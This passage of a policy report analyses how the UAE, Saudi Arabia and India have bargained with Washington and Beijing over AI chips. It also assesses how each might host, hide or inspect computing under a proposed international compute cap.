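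Leber points out that the buyer was Lunate, an Abu Dhabi investment firm whose parent company Tahnoun also chairs. G42 had met the American demand, but Tahnoun could still influence the Chinese investments. Leber also cites a magazine profile of Tahnoun that described China's lack of protest as surprising and suggested that the two governments had a private understanding. The private understanding is a guess, but the sale to Lunate did give Beijing less reason to protest.

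Under a cap, a state that controls many companies could similarly move a data centre, or an awkward tenant, from a company that inspectors were watching to one they were not. A register of chips by location would be harder to evade in this way than one by owner, because the chips would still be in the same building.

### The Abu Dhabi campus and the first approvals

The UAE and the United States agreed to cooperate on AI when Trump visited Abu Dhabi in May 2025, and announced a five-gigawatt campus. The campus is to include Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt cluster that G42 is building for OpenAI and Oracle to operate. In late October 2026, G42 still expected the first 200 megawatts to start operating that year, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026).

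Chip deliveries lagged behind the announcements. Emirati officials reportedly promised to invest an extra $1 billion in the United States for every $1 billion of Nvidia chips they could buy. But by October 2025 they had not persuaded Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who wanted American companies in the UAE to receive the chips, to let them go directly to G42.

The Commerce Department relented on 19 November 2025 and approved sales of up to 35,000 Blackwell chips to G42 and Humain, on security and reporting conditions that it did not spell out. The limit was probably 35,000 for each company, since The Week gives a total of 70,000 and Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) describes the shipments as enough to fill a 100-megawatt data centre in each country. At roughly $450,000 for eight chips, G42's share would cost about $2 billion and so require another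 $2 billion of investment in the United States.

G42 had asked for 100,000 chips a year, so the approval covered about a third of one year's request. By July 2026, G42 had received only a "first batch" of unknown size.

A private purchase may also have influenced the decision. Before the approval, Tahnoun bought a $500 million stake in a cryptocurrency company founded by the families of Trump and his Middle East envoy, Steve Witkoff. Nobody has shown that the purchase caused the approval, but the possibility makes the UAE a poor guide to what another host could get by dropping Chinese suppliers, since few governments could or would make the same purchase.

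### Licence-free chips for an approved list

On 10 July 2026, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) moved the UAE into Country Group A:5, which contains many of America's close allies. According to *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026), UAE government agencies, G42 and G42's cloud company Core42 can now receive advanced chips without a licence. So can eight American companies and their subsidiaries: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI.

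Everyone else in the UAE still needs a licence (Morgan Lewis, *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status*, 2026), including state-owned companies that are not on the list. A company can ask to join the list and should get a decision within 30 days. BIS intends to look favourably on applications involving MGX, an AI investment firm that G42 and an Abu Dhabi state fund launched in 2024.

The exemption for G42 and Core42 expires on 6 April 2027. To keep it, they must become American companies by then or apply to BIS for renewal. Emirati officials have reportedly promised that American investors will own most of G42. In July the Wall Street Journal reported that the company was considering selling some shares to Americans, according to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan's *«وول ستريت جورنال»: «جي 42» تبحث بيع أسهم إلى مستثمرين أمريكيين* (2026). That would be a far smaller step than giving up a majority,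 which would require Tahnoun to accept much less control of a company he has used as an instrument of national policy.

Just Security considers the change a large concession for little in return. It found no new Emirati security commitments and no visible concessions on China or Russia. It also warned that Chinese companies would find it easier to use chips in the UAE remotely, because the limits on remote use had been conditions of licences that G42 no longer needed. Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, rejected some of the commentary on the rule as "inaccurate" and argued that the new status would strengthen AI security (Combs, 2026, *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*).

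The American rule of November 2026 largely addressed the warning about remote access, because its limit on Chinese-headquartered customers applies in every country and the July exemption does not override it. G42 can therefore install a hall full of Nvidia chips without a licence, but its suppliers need one if they know it will rent Alibaba more computing power than about 760 H100s provide.

The November rule also restored licence requirements for countries in Group D:4, as Morrison Foerster explains. Saudi Arabia is still in that group and the UAE left it in July, so Microsoft needs a licence to bring chips into Riyadh but not into Abu Dhabi.

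### Humain's slower start

Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman launched Humain in May 2025, seven years after the UAE founded G42. Because Humain was new, it had less to give up than G42. It pledged not to buy Huawei equipment, according to The Week, while the American Security Project describes a broader promise to divest from China. The pledge helped Humain get the same approval as G42 to buy Blackwell chips in November 2025, and some of the chips arrived the next month.

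Humain had advertised a plan to buy up to 600,000 Nvidia chips over three years, and the approval covered about 6 per cent of that number. In May 2026, its executives described ambitious plans on a popular Saudi podcast but gave few details, and some listeners mocked them online.

Progress has been steadier since. In August, Humain and the American companies AMD and Cisco announced that a cluster of AMD's AI chips was serving customers in the kingdom and abroad, according to TradeArabia's *AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026). In October, Humain announced up to 84 megawatts of new capacity with Nvidia. EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026) puts this at about 27,000 chips, starting in late 2026. Even if these chips are in addition to the 35,000 already approved, Humain would have about a tenth of the number it first advertised.

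Those figures imply about 3.1 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and other equipment, compared with two kilowatts in the Middle East Institute memo. At 3.1 kilowatts per chip, 35,000 chips would need nearly 110 megawatts, and a gigawatt would supply about 320,000 chips instead of 500,000. Estimates of a host's chips based on its electricity use could therefore be wrong by half or more, even if nobody tried to hide anything.

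Money could limit Humain as much as licences do. In November 2026, the state-controlled oil company Aramco closed a $2.6 billion deal for 49 per cent of Humain, which values the whole company at about $5.3 billion, according to Arab News' *Aramco closes $2.6bn deal for 49% stake in Humain* (2026). At the rough price used above, 600,000 chips would cost more than $30 billion, so Humain would need several times its own value in loans, state money or payments from customers.

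### What each gave up, kept and gained

The Chinese companies that remain in the Gulf mostly work outside G42 and Humain. Huawei partners with the telephone companies STC in Saudi Arabia and Du in the UAE. Alibaba opened a data centre in Dubai in 2025. Tencent has committed $150 million to cloud services in Saudi Arabia, and Huawei plans to invest $400 million in its cloud region there by 2028. Huawei and the Chinese AI company SenseTime also work on NEOM, a new city the Saudi government is building. The Week reports these ties and says they make the Gulf's turn to American partners fragile.

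| | UAE | Saudi Arabia |
|---|---|---|
| Gave up | Huawei equipment at G42; G42's Chinese investments, sold to Lunate; a promised American majority in G42 | Humain's option to buy from Huawei; possibly other Chinese ties |
| Kept | Huawei in mobile networks; Alibaba's data centre; trade with China | Huawei in mobile networks; Huawei and Tencent cloud services; Chinese firms at NEOM; trade with China |
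| Gained | $1.5 billion from Microsoft; 35,000 chips approved; a planned 5 GW campus; licence-free chips for listed users | 35,000 chips approved; AMD cluster; 84 MW more planned with Nvidia |

Both countries separated their leading AI companies from China but kept most of their other business with it. The separation does not cover software either. Gulf companies need no export licence to download open Chinese models such as DeepSeek's R1 and run them on American chips.

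### Did the chips buy alignment?

Supporters of the chip deals argue that the deals align the Gulf with the United States. The Middle East Institute memo predicts that a Gulf with gigawatts of computing will remain "anchored to the American technology stack". David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, said the deals would "box out China from the Middle East". If this view is right, the Gulf's ties with China should have weakened as its access to chips improved.

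G42 changed, but the UAE otherwise went on dealing with China much as before. Soon after Trump's visit in May 2025, its industry minister led a high-level delegation to China to promote economic cooperation. Its AI minister met China's science minister at an AI conference in Shanghai and later discussed "practical cooperation" with China's ambassador. The UAE also joined BRICS, a group of large non-Western economies that includes China, while Saudi Arabia was invited but left its decision open. Leber concludes that the American deals are unlikely to make the UAE choose sides.

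The opposite claim is that Washington rewarded hedging, because a Gulf ruler who might turn to Beijing is worth more American effort than one who has no alternative. Leber cites Mohammed Alsudairi and Andrea Ghiselli, who found that Saudi commentators think threatening a "dash to Beijing" helps get concessions from Washington, even though they don't expect China to protect Saudi Arabia. The UAE has also received better terms than Saudi Arabia despite joining BRICS.

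But hedging has also limited what the UAE could buy from the United States. Its Chinese ties kept it from buying F-35 fighters, and Washington approved Blackwell chips for G42 only after the company had cut its ties with Huawei. American officials seem to have rewarded the UAE for one specific break with China that they could verify, and then tolerated its other Chinese ties.

The exemption of July 2026 fits neither claim very well. In *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security attributed it to the UAE's position as a defence partner and its support for American interests, including the American campaign against Iran. The Jerusalem Post's *US rewards UAE aid in Iran war with expanded access* describes the change as a reward for military help. Singapore had investigated chip fraud and admitted American inspectors, but still ended up on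 the list of risky countries. A host could infer that the United States rewards help in a war more than careful policing of chips.

If so, the Gulf's record is little evidence of how well either state would enforce a cap, but it suggests that both would accept a narrow rule in return for a definite reward. The requirement that one company keep Huawei equipment out of its data centres was such a rule, and the powers could write a similar one about unreported chips.

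### Iranian strikes on Gulf data centres

The United States and Israel attacked Iran in February 2026, and Iran retaliated against the Gulf states. According to the German broadcaster DW, Iran aimed thousands of missile and drone strikes at the UAE, where its targets included offices and data centres of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia.

Iran hit two Amazon data centres in the UAE directly in early March. A drone landed near an Amazon site in Bahrain, damaging it and cutting its power, and a strike in April disrupted the company's operation there again. Fragments from an intercepted weapon lightly damaged an Oracle building in Dubai. The think tank AGSI concludes that the attacks changed the risk of investing in AI in the Gulf. After a ceasefire collapsed in July, Iranian missiles hit Amazon's data centres in Bahrain again. By then, Amazon's servers in both countries had been offline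 since early March.

Before the war, one of the UAE's attractions was speed. Some Just Security contributors estimate that connecting a 100-megawatt data centre took about 22 months there, compared with two years in the United States. Their model then adds a six-month delay, a 10 per cent increase in construction costs other than computing equipment, and yearly war insurance at 0.5 per cent of the money invested, or $50 million a year on a $10 billion site. With these additions, which they consider fairly conservative, a data centre in the UAE would probably earn less than one in the United States.

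Others think the damage to the Gulf's prospects is smaller. Soliman (2026), in *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans*, argues that Iran tried and failed to create hesitation about the UAE's plans. Satellite images suggest that work on Stargate UAE continued during the fighting, though probably more slowly. The Gulf still has cheap energy and rich funds, as Fortune's *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (2026) noted in March. The later deals with Humain also show that American companies have not given up on the region.

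Emirati investors are spreading their risk by investing in data centres abroad. Semafor's *The risk-off sentiment in Gulf data centers may be overblown* (2026) reported that analysts expected the UAE to stay active but perhaps look abroad for sites. MGX, an Emirati state investor, has increased its investment in a Paris data centre built around the French AI company Mistral. In June 2026 it was also considering a deal worth billions for DayOne, which operates large sites in Johor, Malaysia, according to Zawya's *Abu Dhabi's MGX weighs multi-billion deal for data centre operator DayOne*. If the DayOne deal goes ahead, MGX could have influence over chips that Malaysia was responsible for inspecting.

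### Trust in American protection

American data centres in the Gulf became targets in the war, although many people had hoped they would give the United States another reason to defend the region. CSIS asks whether alignment with Washington was "the cause of the threat, rather than the cure for it", and reports that Gulf governments are asking why they are suffering the consequences of a war they did not start.

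Trust in the United States was already weaker after September 2025, when Israel, an American ally, bombed Qatar's capital, Doha, even though Qatar hosts a large American air base. In response, Qatar sought firmer American guarantees and Saudi Arabia strengthened its security partnerships in the region, but neither turned to China.

China has held occasional exercises with Gulf forces but has no permanent base there. In 2023 it helped Saudi Arabia and Iran restore relations, which was useful but required no promise to defend anyone. An American congressional commission concluded in 2024 that China did not appear to want the United States' role as the region's main security provider. Even if China came to want that role, it could hardly replace American air defences in the middle of a war.

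The war seems to have both lowered the Gulf's trust in the United States and increased its need for American help. The UAE was openly frustrated with Washington in early summer, but it supported the American campaign. Freifeld (2026), in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, reports that the July rule also eased exports of military equipment, commercial satellites and spacecraft. A government that needs these exports to defend its cities will be reluctant to refuse a request from the United States.

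### American companies as the tenants to watch

If the campus in Abu Dhabi is completed as planned, its biggest users will be American. In Saudi Arabia, Humain's latest expansion reserves 50 of its 84 megawatts for an unnamed American customer, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). Undeclared capacity in either country is therefore at least as likely to serve an American company as a Chinese one, so a cap raises a different worry there than in Johor.

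An American tenant could declare all its chips and still break the cap by lying about what they were doing. At 3.1 kilowatts per chip, the campus's first 200 megawatts could run about 64,000 chips. If these were as fast as GB300s and ran at 40 per cent of their top speed, they would reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the limit in MIRI's draft agreement, in a little over four hours. Humain's unnamed customer, with about 16,000 chips, would need about 17 hours. Monthly visits could easily miss such runs, so inspectors would need to monitor these sites continuously.

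Under MIRI's draft, a Chinese inspector would have to check the code for a monitored OpenAI training run in Abu Dhabi and approve the run. The United States would dislike this anywhere, especially in a country where its forces are based. It might prefer to keep such runs at home, or it could ask the UAE to object to each Chinese inspector in turn, which the draft permits. The UAE could then obstruct inspections for months without formally refusing one.

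American protection makes this kind of request hard to refuse. In the earlier model, a host has less to lose from being caught if a great power protects it. China could respond by restricting trade or withholding parts for mobile networks, but the UAE might fear losing air defences more. The UAE would also have less reason to doubt its protector than a host that relied on a secret Chinese promise, since the United States has troops and companies there that it would want to protect anyway. After the war, though, Emirati leaders might value an American promise less than they once did.

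If G42 does become an American company, the problem will grow. American agencies could demand its records directly, which would help them find Chinese customers, but the main operator in the UAE would then answer to the United States. China might reasonably insist on more inspectors in Abu Dhabi than in Johor, where American and Chinese companies both rent space and have some reason to report each other.

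There is still a risk from China, but it is more likely to come from the cloud services of Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent than from G42 or Humain, which would endanger their supply of Nvidia chips if they helped China. Huawei could put its own AI chips in its Saudi cloud region, and American suppliers would have no record of them. The Saudi government would have to inspect the site itself and risk annoying a company that supports the country's telephone networks.

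War damage would make any chip count less reliable. MIRI's draft treats broken chips as working ones until inspectors certify that they have been destroyed. After a missile strike, a host could claim to have lost several thousand chips in a burned hall and quietly move some of them elsewhere. Inspectors might be unwilling to visit a site still under threat, and an honest government would find it hard to prove what had happened.

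### National models and the limit on training

The Gulf states want to rent out chips and also build advanced models, which a strict cap would prevent. The UAE has developed the Falcon models and Saudi Arabia has ALLaM, an Arabic language model. Peng Xiao, G42's chief executive, called open models at the frontier "essential" when the company joined an alliance started by Nvidia in July 2026 (Combs, 2026, *UAE's G42 joins Open Secure AI Alliance started by Nvidia*).

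One Emirati model is already over MIRI's limit. In 2023, an Abu Dhabi research institute released Falcon 180B, which has 180 billion weights and learned from 3.5 trillion tokens, or pieces of text. A common rule of thumb multiplies the two numbers by six to estimate the FLOP used in training:

6 × 180 billion × 3.5 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁴.

That is nearly four times the draft's limit. To sign, the UAE would have to promise not to train another model with that much compute, as it did three years ago on much older chips. Under a higher limit of 10²⁶ FLOP, it could still train a model with more than twenty times as much compute.

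The UAE and Saudi Arabia may be giving up less than their ambitions suggest. Even before the war, Saudi officials had begun to emphasise using AI over training new models. The UAE's AI minister said his country was expanding in a measured way and not building "blindly" ahead of demand. Recent projects include banking tools that G42 is developing with the Spanish bank Santander, and industrial systems from Aramco and IBM. By one estimate, about 15 per cent of the UAE's AI workers had studied in the country, compared with more than half in Saudi Arabia. The UAE could therefore find it hard to keep a research team together in wartime.

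Peng also presents AI services as a possible UAE export. Much of that business would survive a cap, because MIRI's draft lets data centres keep running existing models for customers. A cap would also stop the American and Chinese front-runners from moving further ahead. A Gulf government that privately doubted it could catch them might find this attractive, though it would give up hope of joining them.

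The UAE would probably bargain over its own growth. It has planned for five gigawatts of data centre capacity, and a limit on worldwide chip production could leave much of that unused. It might accept inspectors in return for a fixed share of new chips, a say in future limits and protection for declared sites. China and the United States could both promise not to attack those sites, but only the United States could help defend them against Iran, so the UAE would still depend on Washington under a joint cap.

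Saudi Arabia would probably first ask for the same terms the UAE had received. Just Security expected it to seek the same export status, which it still lacked as of the November rule. Saudi Arabia has fewer chips than the UAE, so it has less to trade for concessions but also less to declare. Most of the chips it hopes to buy still need American approval. The United States could offer licence-free chips in return for early Saudi enforcement. That offer would work only if China agreed, because under a joint cap China would want to know how many chips Saudi Arabia was getting and who would use them.

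## How India has bargained with Washington and Beijing

Of the five hosts, India has the most reason to welcome a limit on Chinese computing, and the most reason to reject one that the United States and China wrote without India. Indian and Chinese troops fought on the disputed Himalayan border in June 2020, and at least 24 soldiers died. India has 1.4 billion people and its own government AI programme. It has also long stayed out of arrangements it considers unequal, above all the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and in 2008 it won an exemption from nuclear trade rules without signing that treaty.

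India is a more typical host than it first appears, because its home market matters less than its size suggests. According to Rhodium Group's October 2026 report *Hyperscaler Heaven?*, Indian customers leave much of the country's AI computing unused even at subsidised prices, so new data centres will mostly serve foreign cloud companies.

### Tax terms and the building boom

In February 2026, Finance Minister Nirmala Sitharaman offered foreign cloud companies a tax holiday until 2047 on services they sell to the world from Indian data centres (W.Media, *India offers tax holiday till 2047 to foreign cloud service providers*, 2026). They must serve Indian customers through an Indian reseller. The government decides which companies qualify (Vikaspedia, *Budget 2026–27 sets the stage for India as a global hub*), so it could exclude Alibaba without passing another law.

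If the data centre belongs to a company related to the cloud provider, the tax office will accept a profit margin of 15 per cent. If such a site cost $1 billion a year to run and the margin applied to those costs, its taxable profit would be $150 million. At a company tax rate of about 25 per cent, India would collect some $38 million. State governments add their own concessions on land, power and duties. The Indian treasury would therefore lose little directly if a cap left some data halls idle.

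India's government counts about 1,575 MW of installed data-centre capacity, and the rating agency Crisil expects five times as much by March 2030, according to EconoTimes' *India Could Gain From U.S. AI Spending Cooldown, Mittal Says* (2026). Rhodium Group counts more than $300 billion of investment commitments in a year, while Outlook India's *Trump AI Data Centre Tax Threat* (2026) puts the pipeline at $160 billion.

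Google's $15 billion campus in Visakhapatnam, on the east coast, is among the largest American projects. Introl's *India's AI infrastructure boom* reports another $17.5 billion from Microsoft and $12.7 billion from Amazon's cloud business. Among Indian companies, Reliance has announced a 3 GW campus in Jamnagar that could cost $20–30 billion, according to CSIS. The cloud company Yotta plans to install 95,000 Nvidia chips in Delhi for $7.5 billion, according to Compute Forecast's *Yotta’s $7.5B GPU Bet Reshapes India’s AI Race*.

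Public computing is smaller. The government's IndiaAI Mission has a budget of ₹10,372 crore, a little over $1 billion (Ayndri, 2026, *Navigating the Resource Costs of India's AI Infrastructure*). It gives researchers and start-ups subsidised access to about 38,000 chips. If all of them were as fast as H100s and worked together, they could reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the limit in MIRI's draft, in about 18 hours. But the chips are of several kinds and are spread across different operators, so a single run on all of them isn't realistic.

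### Chinese suppliers and the thaw with Beijing

India began restricting Chinese business before the other hosts faced much pressure to. From April 2020, it required investors from countries that share its land border to get government approval. After Indian and Chinese troops fought that June, India banned TikTok and 58 other Chinese apps. In 2021 it left Huawei and ZTE out of its trials of 5G mobile networks. India acted mainly on its own fears, whereas G42 and Humain gave up Huawei equipment to get American chips.

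India's relations with China have since improved. The two countries agreed on border patrols in October 2024. In August 2025, days after the United States doubled its tariffs on most Indian goods to 50 per cent, Prime Minister Narendra Modi visited China for the first time in seven years. Direct flights resumed that autumn. The timing of the visit is consistent with India hedging between Washington and Beijing, although relations with China had begun to improve before Trump returned to office.

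None of those steps concerned computing power, and the thaw seems to have limits. *India Joins US-Led Pax Silica Coalition To Secure Semiconductor Supply Chains* (Ahmad, 2026) reports that China opposed India's entry into Pax Silica, the American supply-chain initiative. Rhodium Group describes Beijing as obstructing India's efforts to become a manufacturing alternative to China, efforts that still depend on Chinese inputs.

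India is more open to Chinese software. In January 2025, its technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said India would host DeepSeek's open models on Indian servers, which would keep users' data in the country. Rhodium Group thinks Chinese models could also help India's national AI projects, after attempts to build frontier models from scratch struggled.

### Chips in the talks with Washington

CSIS judged that the AI Diffusion Rule's limits would hurt India more than any other country except Malaysia, though India's reliance on American cloud companies offered some protection. Raja Mohan (2026) wrote in *India and the United States* that the limits hampered India's ability to train large models. If the 95,000 chips in Yotta's plan are about as fast as GB300s, that one company would hold about seven times the basic limit for the whole country, which CSIS puts at roughly 13,000 GB300s.

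The Indian government sought access to American AI chips through talks. In February 2025, Modi and Trump promised a joint roadmap for building American AI infrastructure in India. The US Bureau of Industry and Security dropped the AI Diffusion Rule three months later, but American companies and allied governments had objected to it too, so the decision is weak evidence of India's bargaining power.

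The trade framework of February 2026 is better evidence. In the Ministry of Commerce and Industry's *United States-India Joint Statement* (2026), the two governments said they would significantly increase trade in GPUs and other data-centre goods, and cooperate on export controls and investment reviews. India agreed to remove import licensing that delayed or limited sales of American computing equipment. The United States lifted a penalty over Russian oil and then cut its general tariff on Indian goods from 25 to 18 per cent, according to Thompson Hine's *President Trump lowers IEEPA-based tariffs on India* (2026).

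India promised less than Malaysia had four months earlier. Malaysia agreed to adopt measures equivalent to American restrictions when it shared the concern behind them. The Indian text calls for "complementary actions" against other countries' non-market policies and does not name China. It also lets either side modify its commitments if the other changes the agreed tariffs. That clause became relevant the same month, when the Supreme Court struck down Trump's emergency tariffs.

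The deal did not guarantee India a specific number of chips. Business Today's *Geopolitics of GPUs* (2026) calls it strategic reassurance and notes that it did not immediately change export rules. An Indian government planning around American chips still had to trust that Washington would keep approving their export.

On 20 February, India signed the Pax Silica declaration and a separate AI partnership with the United States. Raja Mohan describes Pax Silica as a practical coalition for securing minerals and other materials that chipmakers need, so signing it did not commit India to police training runs. The AI partnership is more relevant to a compute cap, and its tone is hostile to one. It rejects the "paralysis of fear" and favours growth and entrepreneurship, according to IANS's *US, India bet big on AI, reject fear politics*. Indian diplomats could cite this language if Washington later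 asked India to limit training.

India has kept some distance even inside the Pax Silica coalition. At a coalition meeting in June 2026, S. Krishnan, the senior official at India's technology ministry, said countries should avoid depending too heavily on any single place or source for critical technology (South Asian Herald, 2026). Most participants probably had China in mind, but the principle applies equally to American chips. Rhodium Group goes further than any Indian official, arguing that a country that hosts foreign computing and deploys foreign models cannot stay neutral.

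In November 2026, the new BIS rule left India off the list of countries with a higher risk of diversion. Ryan Fedasiuk of the Foundation for American Innovation, an American think tank, said the South-East Asian countries on the list had served as transshipment networks, according to Hindustan Times' *US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use* (2026). In an article on the restrictions, the Hindi newspaper Patrika (2026) said India had a chance to become a global hub, with Reliance, Adani and Tata already working on large projects.

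Four days after BIS issued the rule, Trump threatened a "tremendous tax" on American companies that build data centres abroad. He gave no details and said he had not yet told his own officials, according to *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas* (Mollman, 2026). The only project he singled out was in Finland. But he had met the leaders of India, Japan and Australia that same week, and such a tax would affect India heavily because its largest foreign investors in data centres are American. India had signed everything Washington asked of it on chips, but it still could not be sure that the data centres would be built.

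### Would India supply China?

The border dispute is a good reason to think the Indian government would not secretly supply China with computing power. Hidden chips in India could strengthen the Chinese army that faces India's at the border. The arrangement would also give India proof that China was cheating, and India could trade that proof to Washington for major concessions. China would very likely look for undeclared capacity in other countries first.

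Rhodium Group expected Chinese developers to want India's spare computing for as long as American rules allowed remote access. The BIS rule issued three weeks later still allows remote access without a licence below a threshold of about 760 H100s. A private operator with ten unlinked sites, each just under the threshold, could rent almost 7,600 H100s to Chinese customers this way. An operator with half-empty data centres and debts to pay might find that tempting under a cap as well.

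Indian controls on re-export have also failed to satisfy Washington's allies. In October 2024, Bloomberg reported that a Mumbai pharmaceutical company had sent more than a thousand advanced Dell servers to Russia. The case is weak evidence of New Delhi's attitude to Beijing, because Russia is an old partner and China is a rival. But it does suggest that traders could get chips out of India if officials were not watching for them.

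China's control of industrial inputs is the best reason to doubt that India would keep compute from China. Beijing could offer steady supplies of rare earths or machinery in return for lax inspection, and an Indian government under pressure over factory jobs would have to consider it. But accepting would mean arming India's rival, and the government would face ruin at home if the deal became public. Deliberate supply by the Indian state therefore looks very unlikely, though leaks through private companies are more likely.

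### Hosting American capacity beyond a cap

India would object less to hidden American computing, because the extra capacity would help keep China behind and reward the companies investing most in India. Rhodium Group reports that American demand for computing exceeds domestic supply, so there would be customers for the extra capacity.

As in Abu Dhabi, a tenant could declare every chip and lie about how the chips were used. Only a small part of a large campus would have to break the rules, and even clear satellite images of the site could fail to reveal the violation. If 10,000 of the roughly 320,000 chips at a one-gigawatt site were GB300s doing banned training at 40 per cent of their top speed, they would pass 10²⁴ FLOP in 28 hours and 10²⁶ in less than four months.

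One argument against this is that the tax revenue may not justify the risk of Chinese retaliation. The earlier tax example suggests that the Indian government would earn only tens of millions of dollars a year from a billion-dollar operation. China could respond by stopping component supplies, withholding rare earths or sending more troops to the border. The United States would therefore have to offer something much larger than the tax revenue, such as jet engines, a guaranteed supply of chips or lower tariffs.

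India would also have to trust Washington's promise. Raja Mohan recalls that Trump's involvement in the India–Pakistan conflict of May 2025 revived suspicions in New Delhi that the United States favours Pakistan, and that the tariff dispute damaged goodwill. American troops do not defend India as they do the UAE. If China exposed the scheme, an American president might blame the Indian operator and drop the matter.

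Secrecy would be difficult in India, which has competitive elections and a combative press. Rhodium Group expects local opposition to grow as data centres use land, water and power but create few jobs. People fighting a data centre over its water supply will look for its documents, and some of its technicians will talk to them.

For these reasons, an explicit secret agreement with Washington seems less likely in India than in the UAE. It is more plausible that India would fail to check how American companies used their chips. Indian inspectors might count Google's chips every quarter but accept the company's account of what they were running, and no minister would have to approve anything. China would find this hard to distinguish from complicity, so it would probably demand continuous monitoring of American sites in India from the start.

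India could also openly refuse to join and go on hosting American companies. Under MIRI's draft, Washington would then have to restrain those companies in India and stop sending India chips. If Washington did so, India would be left with ageing hardware, but if it didn't, Beijing would have good reason to leave the agreement.

### A seat or an exemption as the price of joining

No Indian official has said what India would want in return for accepting a compute cap. India's statements are more general. In PMIndia's *India-Japan Joint Statement on cooperation in the field of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, the two prime ministers said that choices about governing AI would have long-term effects on the international order. DW concluded from the AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026 that India wants a say in whose terms countries follow when they build and use AI. India's history makes it fairly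 safe to predict that it would demand a seat in return.

The two-member council in MIRI's draft would give India the least of what it wants. The draft does allow new members with leverage over AI development, and India could point to its data centre campuses, engineers and population. The United States might like the idea, but China probably would not, since it has never endorsed India's bid for a permanent seat on the UN Security Council. A third council member could also block challenge inspections, which require unanimity, and Beijing would expect India to use that power to protect American sites. China might ask for a friendly country to join at the same time. The version with ten elected seats would be easier for China to accept, but India would have to take turns with its neighbours.

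The most dangerous form of exemption would be permission to train national models above 10²⁴ FLOP, because other hosts would demand it too and foreign developers could try to work through an Indian partner. It may also be less useful to India than it seems, given the trouble its developers have had. Rhodium Group predicts that India will want reliable access to frontier models, stable tariffs and a role in allied manufacturing in return for closer alignment with the United States. If India asked for the same things under a cap, the two powers could grant most of them without weakening the limit.

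Inspection may be harder to settle than training. MIRI's draft would put a Chinese inspector inside Google's campus in Visakhapatnam, the city where India's eastern fleet has its headquarters. Any Indian government would be very unlikely to agree. India would more likely offer its own inspectors, cameras that the United States and China could both check, or officials from countries it trusts. China would have to decide whether that was good enough for a site full of American chips.

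India could hold out longer than the other hosts, since its trade with the two powers is small relative to its economy. But most of its computing does not exist yet. It has 1.6 GW in operation and needs several more years of American chips before its data centres are large enough to worry the two powers much. If they agreed a cap in 2027 and stopped chip deliveries to non-members, much of India's planned capacity would stay empty. By 2030, with perhaps 8 GW, India could ask for much more. It therefore has reason to prolong the negotiations while its data centres fill up, which gives the two powers reason to settle early.

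Once it joined the cap, India would have useful ways to enforce it. A typical data-centre project needs 30 to 40 separate approvals, according to Rhodium Group, and the records could help inspectors find sites and their owners. The government could also make the tax holiday conditional on reporting chips and customers, which would give foreign companies a reason to cooperate until 2047. But the states would have to do much of the work, because they run the police and control land. A state that had promised its voters jobs from a new data-centre campus might be slow to investigate it.

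## What governments and opinion surveys say about choosing sides

The preferences of people close to a government, the agreements it signs and its actions can all differ. Malaysia and Singapore have both helped enforce American chip controls. Yet in a regional survey in early 2026, about two-thirds of respondents from each country thought South-East Asia should side with China if it had to choose between China and the United States. The two governments have also joined rival groupings, with Singapore in an American-led supply-chain pact and Malaysia in a Chinese-led AI organisation.

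### Who answers the State of Southeast Asia Survey

*The State of Southeast Asia* (Lin, Martinus and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of a survey that the ISEAS–Yusof Ishak Institute, a research institute in Singapore, has run every year since 2019. For the 2026 edition, 2,008 people from all eleven members of ASEAN, the regional association, answered online between 5 January and 20 February 2026. They included 246 Singaporeans and about 195 Malaysians.

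ISEAS surveys people who can inform or influence policy, rather than ordinary voters, and screens them for knowledge of ASEAN and interest in current affairs. Respondents work in business (the largest group), government, research, the media, civil society and international organisations. Only about 42 of the Malaysians and 56 of the Singaporeans worked for a government, and few of those are likely to advise a cabinet on AI or foreign policy.

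In one question, respondents must choose whether ASEAN should side with China or the United States if it were "forced to align itself with one of the strategic rivals". The table gives the share who picked China. Figures for the first two years come from ISEAS's *The State of SEA 2024* (2024), and those for the last two come from Lin and colleagues.

| Share choosing China | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
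|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASEAN average | 38.9% | 50.5% | 47.7% | 52.0% |
| Malaysia | 54.8% | 75.1% | 70.8% | 68.0% |
| Singapore | 38.9% | 38.5% | 47.1% | 66.3% |

The average weights every country equally, so Laos counts as much as Indonesia. The 2026 average was the first to include Timor-Leste. Without Timor-Leste, China's share would have been 51.4 per cent.

Even a random sample of this size would have a margin of error of about two percentage points for the region and six or seven for a single country, and ISEAS's sample is not random. The region's 52–48 split is therefore close to a tie, and Malaysia's decline since 2024 could be noise. Singapore's rise of 19 points in one year is too large to be noise, though a different mix of respondents may account for some of it.

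### Why the answers moved

In 2024, China's share in Malaysia rose by 20 points. ISEAS linked the rises in Malaysia, Indonesia and Laos to trade, investment and China's Belt and Road infrastructure programme. The war in Gaza probably contributed too. Support for China had strengthened significantly in Indonesia, Malaysia and Brunei, ASEAN's three Muslim-majority members, according to a commentary from ISEAS (2024). The war was also the region's top geopolitical concern that year, according to IDSA, an Indian defence research institute.

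Southeast Asian opinion swung narrowly back to the United States in 2025. IDSA attributed this partly to hopes that Trump would end the wars in Ukraine and Gaza, and partly to distrust of China over the South China Sea. But ISEAS had collected the answers by 15 February, according to Asia News Network's *US reclaims spot as Southeast Asia’s preferred superpower*, before Trump announced sweeping tariffs on 2 April. The results came out the same week as the tariffs, and The Diplomat's *The Latest ‘State of Southeast Asia’ Survey is a Time Capsule* (2025) treated them as already out of date.

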